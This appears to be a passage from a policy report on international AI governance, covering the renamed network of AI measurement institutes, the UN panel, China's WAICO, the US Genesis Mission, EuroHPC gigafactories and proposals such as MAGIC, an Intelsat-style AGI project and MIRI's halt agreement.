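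The members adopted a mission statement, not a treaty, so the network has no legal power over companies or its own members. To test a closed model, it depends on access that a developer gives to a member such as CAISI. Its joint exercises have mostly been about whether institutes can test the same thing in the same way:

- **November 2024:** The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. Small differences in how they set up a test could change the results.
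- **Early 2025:** Singapore led tests of two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to get around safeguards. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. AI systems that graded the answers also varied in reliability, so people had to check their work.
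- **July 2025:** Singapore led tests of whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, while the British institute led tests of hacking ability. Because testing agents was so new, the institutes concentrated on problems with their methods and did not try to rank the models.

These results are modest, but an agreement on pacing would need them. Suppose two countries agreed that a developer must stop training if its model completed at least half of a set of hacking tasks. An American tester who allowed the model one attempt at each task might measure 40%, while a Chinese tester who allowed ten attempts might measure 60%. They would disagree about whether the developer had to stop, even if both were honest.

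In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the speed of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, describe the renaming as part of a wider trend. The British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, and the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the American institute's name in June.

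The renamed network kept all ten members, including the United States. The American institute does not appear among the participants in the July 2025 exercise, but the Commerce Department's standards agency later published the members' agreed practices for automated tests (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). The network's purpose has also changed, which may matter more than its new name. British ministers now describe it mainly as a way to build trust so that more people adopt AI. Testers with that aim can still measure a dangerous capability, but they have less reason to ask when a developer should stop.

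The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, compare results, keep records and elicit a model's capabilities, which means giving the model the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance. A tester who skips elicitation could judge a model safe only because it was badly prompted.

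The guidance is for outside evaluators, so the auditors hired under the White House Accord could use it. Canada's institute has also proposed that evaluators publish their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The French institute recommends starting with the decision a test will inform. Governments have not yet linked a result from the network to any decision about a company.

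### The UN scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. It settled the details in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Both deal only with non-military uses of AI, so neither could discuss the military promise that Scott Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

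The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed them to the General Assembly after an open call that attracted more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes an annual report that summarises the evidence without telling governments what to do. Bengio is a member, so he works on both of the main international assessments.

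The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Two of the panel's members are American academics. The panel can publish without US support, but it cannot make American companies answer its questions, and much of the information it needs about frontier models is private.

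The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who spoke there, wanted the process to be "genuinely multi-stakeholder", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The UN uses "multi-stakeholder" to describe processes that include companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. The resolution asks the two chairs to summarise the discussion but does not ask participants to negotiate a treaty. The next Dialogue will be in New York in 2027.

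### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on all states. In 2004 it used this power in resolution 1540, which requires states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council could in principle require states to regulate frontier AI developers in the same way if it found that AI threatened international peace and security.

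Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026. As invited speakers, they had no vote, and the Council does not appear to have adopted any measure on frontier AI since. The United States and China can each veto any such measure. At a Council debate on AI a year earlier, US official Michael Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Council could act quickly if both governments wanted it to, but they could then also make an agreement between themselves.

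### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile created a separate organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). China counted 38 founding members by August.

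Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The Chinese government presents WAICO as a complement to the UN, which it says should have the central role in AI governance.

A council of all WAICO's members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The council can admit observers and set up working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, writes in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) that each country has one vote and that the council decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The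 agreement covers only civilian AI and creates no independent scientific body or compulsory arbitration.

Sytnik also points out that WAICO can accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on any one donor's share and no public register. Because the headquarters are in Shanghai, China could gain more influence than its single vote gives it. Equal votes in the council matter less if one member pays for most of the work and supplies most of the staff.

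WAICO is a binding international agreement, unlike the summit declarations, but it is much less demanding of developers than the voluntary Seoul commitments. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems compatible and support open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and has offered an AI weather-warning system to 30 of them. These benefits give countries without large AI companies a reason to join that is unrelated to slowing AI development.

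No G7 or EU country has signed. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributes the American absence to opposition to AI regulation, and the European absence to the EU having its own approach, which is probably incompatible. Four of the eleven BRICS members have not signed either, including India, which wants to speak for developing countries itself. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* still warns Western governments against dismissing the organisation, because even without authority over other countries it could influence how they use AI.

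Membership of WAICO has already become part of China's rivalry with the United States. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the supply of chips and other AI inputs. According to Sytnik, US officials drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese organisation could lose their place in the American one. In November, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports. To accept, Trump would need to enter a binding agreement, and he would probably need Congress to fund the annual contributions.

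China's Foreign Ministry announced on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) (Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026)). The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Representatives held a first meeting in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official also called for limits on military AI, which is outside the organisation's scope (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

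It is unclear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two. Many signatories have not finished ratifying the treaty.

### Whether meetings lead to binding rules

The Seoul commitments offer the best evidence that voluntary promises can prepare the way for law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written safety frameworks, but the commitments gave many other developers a deadline to write one. In 2025, California required large developers to publish their frameworks, and signatories to the EU code must send a similar document to the AI Office. Legislators could look at existing frameworks and require what companies had shown they could do, but they still let each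 company set its own risk thresholds.

The testing institutes have also given governments staff who understand frontier models. Without CAISI's testers, the Commerce Department would have had to rely on Anthropic and Amazon when it reviewed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. This expertise can help a government regulate a model or avoid regulating it unnecessarily.

International discussions have also produced a binding treaty that, unlike WAICO's founding agreement, sets rules for how AI is used. It came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. One of its committees began to study the idea in 2019 and another, formed in 2022, negotiated the text, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global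 AI treaty for signature* (2024)). It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit the speed of development. Governments can choose to carry it out through legislation or other measures. Unlike any AI summit, the committees had a permanent organisation behind them and a mandate to write a treaty.

Governments can agree faster on rules for a dangerous product. In 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which provided for research and cooperation but did not require anyone to produce less of the chemicals that deplete it. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on those chemicals. Agreement was easier because there was new evidence of ozone loss and there were few manufacturers, some of which expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few manufacturers, but they have no safer product to sell in its place, and governments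 can measure a model's capabilities much less reliably than they can count tonnes of a chemical.

If summits were replacing legislation, the countries that hosted them should have been slower to legislate, but their record is mixed. South Korea passed a general AI law seven months after the Seoul summit. It includes safety duties for the largest models, though the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. The British Labour government took office in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill to create them. India has preferred voluntary guidelines. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these summits.

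The American case does not fit the replacement argument well either. The Trump administration opposed most binding rules at home and rejected global ones, so it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which contained neither. Signing did not lead it to give up a planned law on frontier AI. Meetings could still do harm if officials cited them as proof that they were dealing with the problem. They also take time. Three years after Bletchley, governments still have no common thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the ministers who promised to work on them will not have another summit until June 2027.

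## Public money for AI development: the Genesis Mission, agreements with allies and European joint undertakings

Governments also sponsor AI development directly, by paying for supercomputers, research teams and scientific data. Most of this money is meant to speed up AI development or to secure a country's share of it. But a government that can pay for joint research on AI could use much the same authority to pay for research on pacing its development.

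### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined this as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

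The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. It did not propose a budget. The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret government plants, cost about 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be around $120 billion.

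Congress has not created such a programme. A year later, President Trump made the same comparison when he launched a much smaller programme with a different purpose.

### What the Genesis Mission order does

Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. In it, he describes a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The programme itself applies AI to scientific research. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs it, complained that people overlook that "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering" (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

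The Energy Department is well suited to run the mission. It has 17 national laboratories and, as of November 2025, the three fastest supercomputers in the world, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The order directs the department to build an American Science and Security Platform that connects supercomputers and cloud services with government datasets, scientific AI models and robotic laboratories. A chemist might ask an AI agent to search decades of test results for promising alloys, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory.

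The order also lets the department work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot give the company money. The department must set rules on who owns the results and vet outside users. Research teams usually keep their inventions and the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* reports that the department had brought in two dozen technology companies by January 2026. A wider consortium of companies, universities and other organisations followed in February and had about 70 members by November.

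Trump based the Genesis Mission order on his authority under the Constitution and the laws, without citing a particular statute. He made the whole order subject to available appropriations, so the mission's size depended on Congress.

### What Congress has paid for

Before Trump signed the order, Congress had appropriated $150 million for AI models for science in the 2025 tax and spending act, available until 30 September 2026 (Counsel Stack's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program*). In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in awards, funded by that act and other appropriations (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*). The awards included $30 million for a consortium at Argonne National Laboratory and $40 million for a cloud service to distribute models and data, according to AIP.

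The Argonne consortium is to build "self-improving" AI models, and the Emerging Technology Observatory lists such models among the purposes of the 2025 act. The term can mean something as narrow as a model that predicts the strength of alloys and learns from each experiment a robotic laboratory runs. But writing AI software is also engineering, so a fund for self-improving models "for science and engineering" could support work closer to the automated AI development that worried the employees who signed the July statement.

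For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee the mission. It proposed to take the money from unspent infrastructure funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The House committee did not fund the office, and it increased the budget of the department's existing Office of Science, which the administration wanted to cut by $1.1 billion.

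FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request, and that a Senate draft from November would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil told FedScoop, "We are limited by funding". Until Congress agrees on a budget, the Energy Department is working at 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law that ends on 11 December.

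The House bill also directs the department to keep Genesis projects within the original purpose of the programmes that fund them, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The same limit would apply to pacing research funded from an existing budget.

The White House's totals are larger because they include much more than new appropriations. In July it announced over $5 billion in commitments from more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants. The Defense Department alone expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the next year (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026), though the later sum depends on Congress.

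In October eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, since a cloud provider can offer capacity it would not otherwise have sold.

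### Progress in the first year

The Department of Energy chose 278 research teams in July, for which it had allocated $250 million. In October it added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six small ones, for a first-year total of 297 projects. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the larger projects include a simulation of an experimental fusion device, a database of RNA structures and the design of computer chips that can survive in space.

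The order gave the department until August to seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform. Officials showed a recorded demonstration at a summit in July, which slightly disappointed some of the audience. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway in the demonstration that lets researchers choose a frontier model and start work without buying access themselves.

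The challenges the White House announced in July range from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to nuclear weapons components. None of them is about measuring, verifying or controlling the pace of AI development. The mission makes the government a large user of frontier models, but it does not pay anyone to train competing ones.

### Japan's part in the mission

The order contains very little about foreign partners. It directs the president's science adviser to identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration, "to the extent appropriate". Japan became the first foreign partner on 4 June 2026. Each country plans to invest $500 million over five years, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Eleven joint teams from American laboratories and Japanese institutes will share supercomputers, including Japan's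 Fugaku, to work on subjects such as fusion, quantum computing and new materials.

The $1 billion includes computing, data, facilities and expertise, so it is not all new cash. The two governments also signed a statement of intent that gives each country's researchers the same permissions as the other's own, although they were still discussing how to handle important data. Gil said that later partners would have to be strong American allies committed to scientific integrity and democratic values (FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts*), which rules out China.

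Eight days after the Japanese agreement, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, including Japanese scientists, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Equal permission to use the Energy Department's platform therefore does not guarantee access to the models available through it, because a different department can withdraw them.

### Technology agreements with allies and Pax Silica

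The partnership with Japan builds on one of three Technology Prosperity Deals that the Trump administration signed in the autumn of 2025, first with the United Kingdom in September and then with Japan and South Korea in late October. All three are political commitments. They cover joint research in fields such as quantum computing, and their AI sections include promises of friendly regulation and more exports of American or jointly developed technology.

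The deals have no central fund. Much of the money ministers announced alongside the British deal came from companies, including the $30 billion Microsoft planned to spend in the United Kingdom. Japan's promise to invest $550 billion in American industries such as semiconductors and energy is part of a separate trade agreement.

Each deal contains a short passage on testing. CAISI and the partner's AI institute are to work on best practices for measuring AI models and to improve their understanding of the most advanced ones. The two governments could use that passage to justify sharing the results of a dangerous-capability test or developing a common method for deciding when a model has become too dangerous. But none of the deals requires a company to submit a model for testing or mentions slowing development. The United States also suspended the British deal in December 2025 because of trade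 disputes, including one over Britain's tax on digital companies. A joint safety programme that depended on such a deal could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

Pax Silica is a declaration on supply chains that the State Department launched in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its first signatories included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The signatories intend to cooperate on critical minerals, chip manufacturing, energy and data centres, and to reduce their dependence on suppliers that might cut them off, mainly China, though the declaration does not name it.

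The declaration is not binding and sets no rules for AI safety or the pace of development. Members that make chips and chipmaking equipment could still help with pacing by helping to track where large quantities of computing power go, but they would need a new agreement to do so. Some governments joined in the hope of getting more chips, and they might resist using the group to limit how companies use chips.

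### How an EU joint undertaking works

European governments have a more permanent way to pool money. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU set up joint undertakings to carry out its research, technological development and demonstration programmes. A joint undertaking is a legal body with its own staff and budget that can combine EU money with contributions from countries and companies.

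The Commission proposes the founding regulation, and the Council adopts it after consulting the European Parliament. The Council can decide by qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can veto the plan. National parliaments do not have to ratify it as they would a treaty. Several groups have proposed a shared European laboratory, a "CERN for AI", which could be set up under this article.

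The legal basis also limits what the body can do. It could develop ways to verify how much computing power a company had used in training, because that is research, but it could not order the company to stop training. The EU would need to base that power on another part of the treaty, as it did for the AI Act.

EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was set up in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is around €7 billion. The EU supplies about €3 billion of this, the participating countries are expected to contribute a similar amount, and private members (industry associations) account for about €900 million.

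EuroHPC pays up to half the cost of its largest machines, and the host country or group of countries pays the rest. EuroHPC and Germany shared the €500 million cost of JUPITER, a computer in Germany with about 24,000 advanced AI chips. The EU receives computing time in proportion to its contribution and offers it to researchers across Europe in open competitions. The host decides how to use its share.

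The Commission has half of the votes on the governing board, and the participating countries share the other half. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision normally requires 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. The Commission can therefore block a proposal, but it needs the support of countries with at least half of the national votes to pass one. Countries that contribute more have more votes on the purchase of supercomputers. The private members advise the board but do not vote.

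Countries outside the EU can join EuroHPC if they take part in one of the EU funding programmes behind it. Norway and Turkey are members. The United Kingdom joined in 2024, but only through the EU's research programme, so it has access to fewer activities than a full participant. The United States and China are not members.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

EuroHPC was originally set up for scientific computing. In June 2024 the Council amended EuroHPC's regulation so that it could also support AI factories, which give start-ups and researchers access to AI supercomputers along with data, training and technical help. EuroHPC had selected 19 factories by October 2025. It also chose 13 smaller "antennas", including ones in Britain and Switzerland, which connect local users to a factory elsewhere.

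The Council widened the mandate again in January 2026 to include gigafactories. Each would have around 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times as many as JUPITER, and could train very large models. The Commission has proposed raising €20 billion for up to five of them. By June 2025, 76 groups had submitted non-binding expressions of interest.

The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU. If the equipment cost €4 billion and the EU paid its maximum of €680 million, the countries would add at least €680 million and private investors would supply up to €2.64 billion, about two-thirds of the total. The investors would want paying customers, so public officials would have to negotiate any safety conditions before the investors committed their money.

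Europe has also sponsored model training on a small scale. In 2024 four companies won a Commission competition for large language models and shared €1 million and eight million hours of chip time on two EuroHPC computers. Meta used about 31 million hours on faster chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released the same year. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages, has a budget of €37 million. In October 2025 the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring European developers together, but coordination alone will not close such a large gap in computing power.

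### Public and private spending compared

| Programme or company | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 act, AI models for science | $150 million | Appropriation available until September 2026 |
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft | Up to about $467.8 million | Fiscal 2027; not yet law |
| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Grants, datasets and facilities |
| Genesis Mission, companies | $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and other support |
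| US-Japan partnership | $1 billion | Five years; money and shared resources |
| EuroHPC | About €7 billion | 2021 to 2027; EU, national and private contributions |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion | Planned public and private investment |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | Nearly $300 billion | Capital spending in 2025 |

These sums overlap, cover different periods and are not all cash. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses. Even so, the companies are spending far more than the governments. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, or roughly the Senate's draft Genesis budget every two days. In 2024, xAI had already put 100,000 AI chips into a single site, the number the EU plans for each gigafactory. All three companies in the table planned to spend considerably more in 2026.

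Frontier developers that are not part of a technology giant can also raise more money than these public programmes provide. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest up to $500 billion over four years. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres that November. These are only plans, and some of the data centres may never open, but neither company was relying on a public research programme to pay for them.

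### Whether public money buys influence over the frontier

A government can usually attach conditions to its money that it could not impose by order, because the recipient is free to refuse. It could require a company that used a national laboratory to admit inspectors or keep records of its training runs. But a company that disliked the conditions could train its models elsewhere, and losing a grant equal to a few hours of its spending would not deter it.

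The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this objection. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million, which Anthropic risked losing when it refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. A larger contract might have been more persuasive, and another company might have given way. But the case shows that a sum large for a research agency may be too small to change a frontier company's behavior.

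In the Genesis Mission, companies also provide much of the support to the government. If OpenAI withdrew its computing credits, federal researchers would lose access to its models and OpenAI would get the computing capacity back. The government would have even less leverage if its scientists came to depend on those models for their daily work, because an official who wanted to restrict a company's product would then hear objections from colleagues in the national laboratories.

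The best counterargument is that companies need things from governments that money cannot quickly buy. The Energy Department has secure sites, specialists in nuclear weapons and scientific data that nobody else holds. In 2025 it identified four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private data centres. A developer that urgently needed land and electricity might accept a lease that let inspectors check how much computing power it used. The government could gain this influence without matching private spending, but only over developers that wanted the land.

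Small sums can also buy expertise. Britain set up the predecessor of its AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, less than many data centres cost, and leading developers have let the institute test their models before release. The money paid for staff who could find dangerous weaknesses, which gave the companies a reason to cooperate even though the funding created no legal right of access.

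The same is true of the tools that the July signers asked for. Companies have little commercial reason to develop a device that proves to a foreign government how much training a data centre has done. Public money could therefore make a large difference to verification research, even though it adds little to total spending on AI. The national laboratories have relevant experience, since their scientists spent decades developing ways to verify nuclear arms agreements.

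The Energy Secretary could start work on verifying limits on AI training without a new executive order. The Genesis order requires a yearly review of the mission's challenges, and the Secretary could add this topic at the next review. A 2021 federal law already authorises the department to research ways to make AI more reliable, which might cover part of the work. The rest would need a suitable appropriation. The department could then invite Japanese laboratories to join under the existing partnership, though an agreement that included China would need a verification method that Chinese scientists could test for themselves.

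## Designs for a joint international AI project

Companies that don't seek support from the Genesis Mission or EuroHPC can ignore both. Since 2023, researchers have proposed stronger international arrangements, from a shared European laboratory to an agreement that would stop everyone from building superintelligence. No government has adopted any of these proposals. The proposals differ most in what they would forbid outside the project, which largely determines whether they could slow frontier AI or would only add another developer.

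### A laboratory modelled on CERN

Twelve European countries signed the convention for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1953, partly because none of them could afford the largest accelerators alone. Membership has about doubled since then. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public, but it does not stop others from building accelerators.

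In September 2024, the International Center for Future Generations' report *CERN for AI* proposed a European laboratory with trustworthy AI as its mission and €30–35 billion over three years for computing power. The Brussels think tank, now called the Centre for Future Generations, later published a plan for the laboratory, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). Under the plan, the first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They would keep ultimate control, while two independent expert boards would check the laboratory's mission and its decisions on scaling and deployment. Other countries could join an outer tier of membership without seeing sensitive technology. The think tank's legal analysis favoured a joint undertaking, the EU legal form that EuroHPC already uses.

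The plan does not prohibit any AI work outside the laboratory. The laboratory could produce safety methods that companies have no commercial reason to develop, and give European governments their own experts. But if it succeeded, it would also add another competitor at the frontier.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how slow such a project can become. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its founding agreement in 2006. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by having their own industries make parts and ship them to France. This spreads the industrial experience, but the parts have to fit together. In 2022 ITER announced defects in sections of the reactor vessel and in cooling pipes, which took years to repair. The members had planned to start the machine in 2016, but the schedule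 published in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034. An 18-year delay at a joint AI laboratory would help people who want to slow AI development only if companies outside the project also held back.

### A single permitted developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a joint laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would pool researchers, money and computing power there. Training runs above a set size would be illegal everywhere else, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would still be allowed.

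Governments would enforce the limit by making cloud providers block larger runs. The providers could do this because they already track how much computing their customers use. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would put pressure on countries that stayed out. Enforcement would be weaker for the several frontier developers that own their data centres. Google, for example, would be enforcing the limit on itself unless a government inspected it.

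MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it could not, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide that a model was safe enough. They also do not address whether governments would agree to the ban. A later version in *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on computing power, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty to impose such a cap, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

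The United States proposed a monopoly of this kind in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

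The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to admit inspectors and reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had the only bombs. Soviet diplomats proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and negotiate controls later, which the Americans rejected because nobody could have checked the destruction. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto in a body where the United States could usually count on a majority. At the end of December, the commission approved the plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin's bomb programme was already under way, so he might have refused any version. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

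MAGIC would have the same difficulty. If China had to open its data centres to inspection before American companies stopped training, those companies would extend their lead in the meantime. If the American companies stopped first, they would have no proof that Chinese companies had stopped too.

### Shares and votes on the model of Intelsat

Intelsat, which owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites, is a more encouraging precedent. The United States had the technology to build the system alone, but the Kennedy administration wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and satellites that served developing countries, where the telephone company AT&T had little commercial interest. Congress passed a law in 1962, the United States and its allies signed interim agreements in 1964, and the satellites reached every continent by 1969.

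Intelsat's members invested in proportion to their expected use of the system and received votes and profits on the same basis. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay a launch but not stop it. Permanent agreements capped the American share at 40% in 1973. The United States had expected to lose influence, and accepted this in return for control over the early choices. Intelsat became a private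 company in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure, but warns that many details of its proposal are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. They would pool money and data centres and hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build artificial general intelligence. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

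Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations. They would also have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research, the danger that worried the July signers. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

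The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. A further 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated by equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

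The draft treaty attached to the proposal does not require the founders' consent, which matters because companies could buy equity but not vote. If 22 points of non-voting equity were excluded from the count, the United States' 52 points would be two-thirds of the remaining 78, enough for it to make even major decisions alone.

Forethought accepts that the project would speed up AI development at first, since it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. But its members would gain a lead that let them pause for a few months at dangerous moments. This is a gamble, because the project would speed up development whether or not its members later voted to pause.

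### An agreement to halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject a joint project for now. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and an international laboratory would not know either. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments pool inspections and intelligence instead of research. It sets different rules for training runs of different sizes:

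- **Up to 10²² operations:** no oversight.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** the developer reports the run in advance and uses only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing.
- **Above 10²⁴:** banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The limit for further training of existing models is 10²³.

Scher and colleagues' upper limit is a thousand times lower than Forethought's. They set it low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025, and people could keep using existing models.

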